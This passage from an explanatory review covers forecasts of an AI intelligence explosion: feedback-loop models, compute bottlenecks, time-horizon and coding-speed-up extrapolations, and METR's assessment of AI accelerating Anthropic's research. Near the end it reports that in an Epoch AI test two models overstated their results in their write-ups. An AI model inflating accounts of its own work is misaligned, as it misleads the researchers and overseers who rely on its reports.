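| Computer hardware | 5–7 |

The figure for algorithms in general is especially rough. Forethought divided the typical class of algorithm's annual efficiency gain on large problems, 28 percent, by the annual growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 percent. The estimate for computer vision has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4, and it is based on how efficiently developers can train a system, although the equation calls for the efficiency of running one.

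Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI. Chan and colleagues report the 90 percent intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third interval, which lies entirely above 1, excludes a feedback loop that fades.

Forethought starts from similar estimates and adjusts them by judgement. It raises r because the data leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, and also leave out new abilities, counting only the ability to do old tasks with less computing power. Correcting for either omission could double r. This gives a best guess of about 1 to 4 for recent conditions. Forethought then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2, because computing power was growing quickly when the past gains were made but would stay fixed in this scenario. These adjustments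 are as large as the differences between the fields, and they move the estimate across the threshold in both directions.

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's averages, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to show how fast an explosion could be. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and find that the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half, after which a year's worth of today's progress would take five weeks. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, when the usual assumption is that it less than doubles. Ord gives 1 as the upper limit in Jones's model. Keeping r almost the same and lowering λ changes the result considerably:

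| λ | β | r | Improvement in software before progress is ten times faster | Time this takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.4 | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 3,700-fold | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.4 | 760,000-fold | 3 years |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 10 billion-fold | 5 years |

The time roughly doubles from the first row to the third, but the room for improvement that the loop needs grows two-thousandfold. Someone who thinks software could improve a thousandfold before reaching its limits would expect a tenfold acceleration only in the first case.

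It is also unclear what A should measure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that the standard model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. Nobody believes this, and if it is false, running more copies of the same AI will help less than the equation implies. The paper separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI does per unit of computing power, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all. Chan and colleagues argue that the same point could favor the loop, because if one genius is worth more than any crowd, a gain in capability could add more research than the equation predicts.

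### Experiments need computing power

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. If AI supplied millions of researchers but no more chips, most of those researchers might be unable to run experiments.

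How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experimenting. Suppose researchers and computing power contribute equally at first, and then the number of researchers grows a hundredfold while computing power stays the same. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, meaning one easily replaces the other, progress becomes 30 times faster. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress becomes slightly less than twice as fast, and adding more researchers could never make it fully twice as fast.

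Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on AI companies to estimate whether researchers and computing power can substitute for each other. In their basic model they can, but when Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of the leading models, the two became complements, each of little use without the other. Chan and colleagues conclude from such limited evidence that a software explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

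Forethought's first reply is that better software reduces the computing power an experiment needs. If a developer can train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can experiment on one. This argument holds only for experiments of a fixed size. The same improvement also lets the developer train a much larger leading model. If a useful experiment has to be, for example, a tenth as large as the leading model, the same computers can still run only as many experiments as before.

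A better reply is that experiments may not have to keep up. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought adds that abundant AI researchers could catch errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and learn more from each result. They could also use methods that need little computing power, such as giving existing models better instructions or tools.

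Some evidence suggests that small experiments can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham's team discusses, found that recent algorithms brought faster progress in large models than in small ones, about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. Cunningham and colleagues show what would happen in an extreme case where software improvements help only up to a limit set by the available computing power. AI researchers could then discover better algorithms but have no machine large enough to benefit from them. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

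Epoch AI also notes that hardware and software have improved at similar speeds, which suggests that one may depend on the other. If so, past estimates of r attribute gains from more chips to researchers. An experiment could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power. They admit this would be expensive, and propose a cheaper substitute, which is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

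### Training each new model takes time

If every round of improvement needs a new training run of about three months, the runs limit how fast progress can become. Forethought answers that developers can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, and that training itself can become quicker. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times more efficient. Developers could finish the next run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for making the model stronger. If they kept doing this, each run would be shorter than the last. Forethought expects retraining to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

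Ord shows that this reply works only if the time for one cycle of improvement, which he calls the generation time, keeps shrinking toward zero. If the generation time has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of improvements can happen before a given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite even if every generation is vastly better than the last. The standard equation doesn't capture this limit because it models improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain feeding back at once.

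He thinks a minimum is very likely. Some loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions and tools, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better and would soon run out of improvements. Finding a better way to train a model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines would take decades.

If each cycle of AI improving AI had a minimum duration, progress could not become infinite in a finite time, but it could still be very fast. If each cycle took a month and doubled AI's capabilities, they would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord finds it plausible that progress would start at its human pace, accelerate as machines took over, settle into much faster exponential growth once the cycles could get no shorter, and finally level off. He adds that even without an explosion, progress at ten times the human pace would fit a decade of advances into each year.

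*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In this model, the length of the development cycle becomes the limit at high speeds, and the growing difficulty of research can later end the acceleration. If several companies learn from each other's improvements, the field can accelerate even when no single company could alone.

### Diminishing returns and limits to intelligence

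The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that believers in a singularity expect a kind of growth that research rarely sustains. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Chip makers have kept roughly to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but doing so now takes some 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

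The equation already allows for this through β, and chips are a poor example of a loop that would fade. Research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 20 times over the same four decades or so. That is nearly five doublings in transistor count for each doubling of effort, which agrees with Forethought's estimates of r for hardware, all far above 1. Research productivity can fall steeply while returns stay high enough for an explosion, provided that the research produces more researchers.

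But chips are among the most successful technologies in history, and Thorstad can point to less favourable cases. For the American economy as a whole, r is about 0.3, and a loop with returns that low would slow down almost immediately. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which comparison is used, and AI software is too new to show which one fits. Even a well-measured r describes only the range over which it was measured. Ord proves more generally that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out an explosion. This gives both Thorstad and Forethought reason to be less confident.

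Thorstad also argues that enormous increases in computing power have often produced only steady, modest gains in performance, as in chess. Ord explains that such comparisons depend on the scale used to measure performance. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains the same number of points each year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Neither scale measures how much better a machine has become at research, which is what the loop of AI improving AI depends on.

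The computer scientist Toby Walsh raises different doubts in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He argues that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. The models assume that AI can do AI research, so this distinction is a reason to doubt that AI will ever drive its own improvement. He also suggests that intelligence may have fundamental limits, as speed does in physics, and that some problems get harder so quickly as they get larger that even exponentially better machines would make little progress on them.

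Few people who study the loop would deny that limits exist, and Ord lists several. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Lower limits include the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, and the information in the available training data. An explosion might stop at any of these limits, or earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

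Forethought replies, much as Tallinn did to Karnofsky, that the limit is unlikely to lie just above human level. It adds that people vary widely in ability and still gain from working in larger and more specialized groups. This is a good argument that there is some room for improvement above human level, but it is less helpful for judging whether that room is a thousandfold or a billionfold. In the table above, whether progress sped up tenfold depended on that difference. Walsh's limits are therefore a stronger objection to a very large explosion than to superintelligence.

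### Partial loops and larger ones

Until AI can do all of AI research, the parts it can't do may limit overall progress, as in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues describe a model whose training involves two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two cost the same at first, making one free halves the total cost, which then stops falling. While the cost was falling, it would look like the start of an explosion, but they call it a growth spurt. They expect the first large gains in work where a machine can quickly check the result.

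Chalmers's worry that one ability might improve much faster than the others applies here too, because the loop needs only the skills that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate in easily checked work, including programming and much of mathematics, than in all kinds of work. This narrower acceleration would meet the definition of an intelligence explosion without necessarily producing superintelligence, although a narrow system might also discover a way of learning that worked for everything else.

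Other feedback loops could make up for weak returns in software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of technologies that help to improve one another. AI can help design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. AI also earns money, which pays for more chips and data. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues adapt from this work, progress accelerates if the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1. A software loop of 0.6 would fade alone, but adding investment loops of 0.3 and 0.2 brings the total to 1.1, so progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same model that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks remain unautomated for a while. These wider loops run more slowly than the software loop.

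Cunningham and colleagues also ask how close today's feedback loop is to sustaining itself, before full automation. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. They assume that doubling all the inputs to research doubles software efficiency, because both have been roughly tripling every year. The loop would therefore sustain itself if every 4.5 points of capability doubled the amount of effective research, an increase of roughly 15 percent per point. Using a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up, they calculate a gain of about 9 percent per point since early 2025.

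By this estimate the loop is too weak to accelerate by itself, though it is getting stronger. But the margin is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software progress as high as tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent already exceeds. But they also think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true speed-up were twofold, each point would be worth only about 4 percent.

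### How likely the modellers think an explosion is

Few of these papers give a probability. Forethought calls a software explosion "at least decently likely" if AI can do all AI research, hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene, but says it can't be confident either way. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give about a 60 percent chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one. Both estimates assume that full automation happens. If there is a 50 percent chance of that this century, the overall chances fall to about 30 and 10 percent.

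Cunningham and colleagues quote two forecasts on other parts of the question. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without help. In a small METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines hardware and software, would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent. A person could agree with both forecasts, because Clark's is about whether AI can build its successor alone and METR's is about whether progress speeds up.

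Chan, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and their co-authors give no probability in their joint paper. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less, and conclude that a "coherent pathway" to one fits the existing evidence. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They believe this automation might soon set off an explosion, and think governments should prepare now because the stakes are so high. That argument would apply whether the probability were 10 percent or 60, so it gives little indication of their estimate.

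The signatories' standing adds less to the technical evidence than it might seem to, because the paper they signed doesn't supply independent measurements. Two of them, Davidson and Daniel Eth, wrote Forethought's paper. The estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, and Whitfill also worked on the computing-power study and on Cunningham's paper, which Chan and colleagues cite for how close the threshold is. The signatures do show that people well outside this small group, including some of the most respected in AI, find the reasoning good enough to endorse.

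Chan and colleagues say that the evidence on computing power is mixed, and that they have no direct evidence on how far long training runs would slow the loop and no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. They expect the supply of human text from the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. AI can learn from its own attempts where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but biology may still depend on slow experiments. Economists have tested their equation only on technologies that improved by a few percent a year. Much of the missing information is held by AI companies, which know how they divide their spending between people, experiments and AI that does research, but have published very little of it.

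## Measurements of AI progress and of AI speeding up AI research

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let outsiders see some of this information. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Within two weeks, several prominent forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier. They reached those dates largely by extending trends, as forecasters had done long before this data existed.

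### Targets borrowed from the brain

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs a quantity that grows steadily and the level it must reach for the milestone to occur. For decades people based this level on the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a second a brain performs and when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

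In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a report known as "biological anchors". She estimated the computation needed to train a system as capable as a human brain, which is far more than the computation needed to run one. Her estimates ranged from roughly the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up to all the computation animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. She then projected improvements in hardware and algorithms and growth in spending to calculate when developers could afford each amount. She estimated a 50 percent chance by 2050, and about an 80 percent chance by 2100, of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

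The lowest and highest anchors differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, so the weights Cotra gave them mattered more than any measurement of brains. The method has still held up fairly well, and its main error seems to have been forecasting AI too late. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a later model by Davidson, which set the training requirement in the same way and originally gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and with newer data the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

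### The length of task AI can finish

Once AI could do useful work, forecasters could extend its performance instead. METR times skilled people on a range of mostly programming tasks, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. A model with a three-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a person three hours, however long the model itself needs. The newsletter Understanding AI gives these figures:

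| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the first ChatGPT) | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months.

The AI Futures Project used this trend to forecast when what it calls an Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. If this takes a horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, getting there from 12 hours takes 7.4 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the Automated Coder arrives in the summer of 2028. If it doubles every seven months, as METR found in older data, the Automated Coder arrives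 in mid-2030. Requiring three working years instead of one adds about six months to the faster forecast and eleven to the slower one.

The project's full model also accounts for a possible slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff, which would delay the date, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it closer. It also includes an upward bend in the trend, which should come at some point because a machine that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. The model then estimates how long AI needs after the Automated Coder to acquire "research taste", meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. Once AI matches the best human researchers in this, it can do all the research, and the model simulates the feedback loop from there.

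In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, used it to estimate a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 60 percent chance that it would arrive within three years. The typical researcher in Grace's surveys gave only a 10 percent chance of vastly superhuman machines within two years of human-level AI, although Lifland starts counting from an earlier milestone.

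The model's developers acknowledge that little of it rests on measurement. Only some of its parameters come from data, and the rest are guesses. When they replaced the older model behind *AI 2027*, their median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later, mainly because of changes to the model and much less because of new evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't trust the model much on dates, and trusted it even less on the speed of an intelligence explosion.

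By April 2026, part of that delay had been reversed. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They now thought the time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That requirement can't be derived from any trend.

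### From task length to coding speed

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend upward, and the answer can change the predicted date enormously.

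They now prefer to extend the coding speed-up, which is how many times faster software engineers at leading companies work because of AI. In the simplest version, the extra speed (the speed-up minus one) doubles at a constant rate. If *u* is the speed-up today, *U* the speed-up an Automated Coder would give, and *d* the doubling time in months, the number of months left is

*d* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1))

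Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speed-up today, a doubling time of five months and a twentyfold speed-up for an Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 21 months and gives May 2028. The target is less uncertain than a time horizon, but the starting point is hard to measure. Keeping his other two numbers and changing only the first gives these dates:

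| Assumed speed-up in August 2026 | Basis for the figure | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low result in METR's trial | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High result in METR's trial | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | September 2027 |

Both the trial and the survey have known biases. METR (2026) warned in February that its trial had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed those tasks up. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measured how much they got done. The true speed-up was therefore probably higher than the trial measured.

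The staff survey probably errs in the other direction. METR (2026) reviewed a similar, earlier survey from Anthropic's February risk report and found the results weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and question framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain could mean AI helps as much as letting every employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour, which it considers very unlikely. Kokotajlo replied in effect that a constant bias would affect the trend less than the level. The surveyed speed-up had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so unless employees' exaggeration had also grown, the extra speed would still have doubled more than three times, as it does in going from 0.25 to 3.

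The three authors used the same model but gave different weights to its methods and parameters. Assuming companies go as fast as technically possible, their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland still gave a 10 percent chance that it would arrive after October 2070. A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But all three methods feed into the same projection of computing power and software, so some of the agreement comes from that shared projection.

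### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) directly examines how much faster AI itself is improving, which even a perfect measure of coding speed would not show. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR no payment other than free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

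The published part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic had never released and dated them by the day most Anthropic employees could first use them. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

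The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty varies, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. A result of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, perhaps because the benchmarks understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were.

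METR's overall judgement therefore depends on evidence beyond the index. Most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. They guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause.

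If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast if the contributions are added, or about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8) if they are multiplied. With multiplication, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a research speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might limit it. The company said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR disclosed which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence and said that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the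 member's work.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than twofold. The confidential version gave a central estimate slightly under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference mattered because a doubling due to AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

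### Other explanations of the faster trend

Soon after the assessment appeared, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a different explanation on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's models also had a one-time speedup of about the same size in late 2025, so Anthropic may have reached the same improvement a year later.

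This fits the fall from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR adds other companies' models, and METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large part at first. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI explains most of the current pace. METR's reasons for that judgement are not public, so outsiders have to decide how much to trust it.

Another possibility is a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models. Earlier in 2026, Todd thought Mythos might reflect an unusually large increase in training computation that Anthropic couldn't sustain (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). METR has since ruled out faster growth in computation as the explanation, and the unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible than a jump alone. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) re-plotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate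 also fitted well, which would still be a large acceleration.

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be helping researchers far more than the figure of two suggests, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better software and more training computation. If each supplied half of past progress and only software has sped up, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a software speedup of two to three times.

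Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. She finds this surprisingly close to her estimate, although METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence.

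Cotra's argument also bears on whether a shortage of computing power would stop an intelligence explosion. In the stricter of the two cases described earlier, even a hundred times as many researchers could not quite double the pace of software progress. If AI has doubled that pace at Anthropic, either that case is wrong or AI has made each experiment more useful, and both explanations would support the feedback loop. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

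### How forecasters responded

Five days later, the AI Futures Project responded with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They took the research speed-up to be 1.7, which they calculated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that progress as a whole was behind that scenario. Barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, all the authors now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

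They dated it in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only paths that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

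The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods use data about the same company from the same year or two. The earliest date needs the most caution. In the full model, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. The reason the model was wrong remained unclear, yet the model was used again after the paths that didn't fit were discarded.

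A result that surprising is also a reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose someone thinks there is a 4 percent chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7, and that METR would be ten times as likely to report such a figure if it were true than if it were false. After reading the assessment, that person should raise the probability to about 29 percent. The forecasters can reasonably choose a higher probability because they never fully trusted their model, but their dates then depend heavily on METR's judgement.

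Paul Christiano's change is more striking because he had long argued for a slow takeoff. In a 2022 comment, he gave such a transition about a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and recently joined OpenAI's board, though he was speaking for himself. Even if he saw only a 30 percent chance that developers wouldn't slow down, his figure would imply a 10 percent chance in the next year alone, which is the lower end of the "double digits" that Tallinn gave a hard takeoff for the whole century.

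The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *"I was seriously wrong"* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026).

These forecasters were reacting to the same news, as with the revisions earlier in the year. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's finding surprised so many people. Anthropic had published an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier, and people inside the companies had been giving short timelines for some time. He thought forecasters were correcting an old mistake. Others had considered reasons for being sceptical. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

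### Agents left to do research alone

METR also found that AI was not yet independently making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". AI can still speed up research considerably. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. But the forecasts for 2027 require AI to replace the researcher as well as the programmer.

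Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had written but not yet published. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and internet access. Those researchers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help, but they rejected both of its papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

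The agents had chosen directions much like the human authors' own. They tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

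Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The main test used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they had prior knowledge of the human method.

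These results conflict with one part of the forecast for early 2027. In the typical path that the AI Futures Project's model kept, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026, but the agents in both tests were well below that level. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but METR didn't try them itself and reported no such ability. The later dates in the table fit the tests more easily, if research taste improves quickly from a low level.

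AI does much better when a computer can score every attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of small language models and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. But the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the whole model family below OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Epoch AI cautions that the general acceleration since 2024 may also be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check, and few benchmarks cover such tasks.

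### What the mathematical results add

AI's greatest recent successes are in mathematics, where computers can check many of the answers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months; the previous record was four in a year. Only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so AI can do more than search for exceptions. These results refute the idea that machines can only recombine what people already know. Estimates of the chance of human-level AI that were low because of that idea should be considerably higher.

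Proofs found by AI are weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because a proof usually doesn't improve the AI that found it. Chess programs surpassed every human player without improving anything except chess. Even results about algorithms may have no practical effect. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a faster method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, based on a proof by an Anthropic model. It lowers the exponent in the running time from 3 to 2.9995. For a network of a million points, that reduces the running time by less than one percent, even if the new method adds no overhead.

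Skill at mathematics could still help with AI research if it carries over. The same companies use closely related models for both, and parts of AI research, such as making a program run faster, have answers that are almost as easy to check as a proof. Success in mathematics makes rapid progress on those parts more likely. But Kirgis's agents could already do the engineering and propose sensible hypotheses. They failed to recognize when an experiment was too weak to answer the question, a flaw that a proof checker can't detect.

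## Why the estimates differ so widely

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together two people who had studied the question for years and still disagreed. Daniel Kokotajlo gave a better than even chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil, who wrote the 2023 paper on explosive growth with Besiroglu and now works at Google DeepMind, gave about 20 percent. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed on much more than he had expected.

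Other gaps between estimates are far larger. Some reflect real disagreement about how AI and the economy work. Others arise because people answer different questions, because organizers select different kinds of respondents, or because some people have an incentive to favor one answer.

### One person, several probabilities

The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, lists his estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and 75 percent by 2045. He gives a 25 percent chance that AGI is followed within two years by an AI that, with its own labs and factories, could advance technology by a century in a single year, and a 75 percent chance that this happens within 50 years of AGI.

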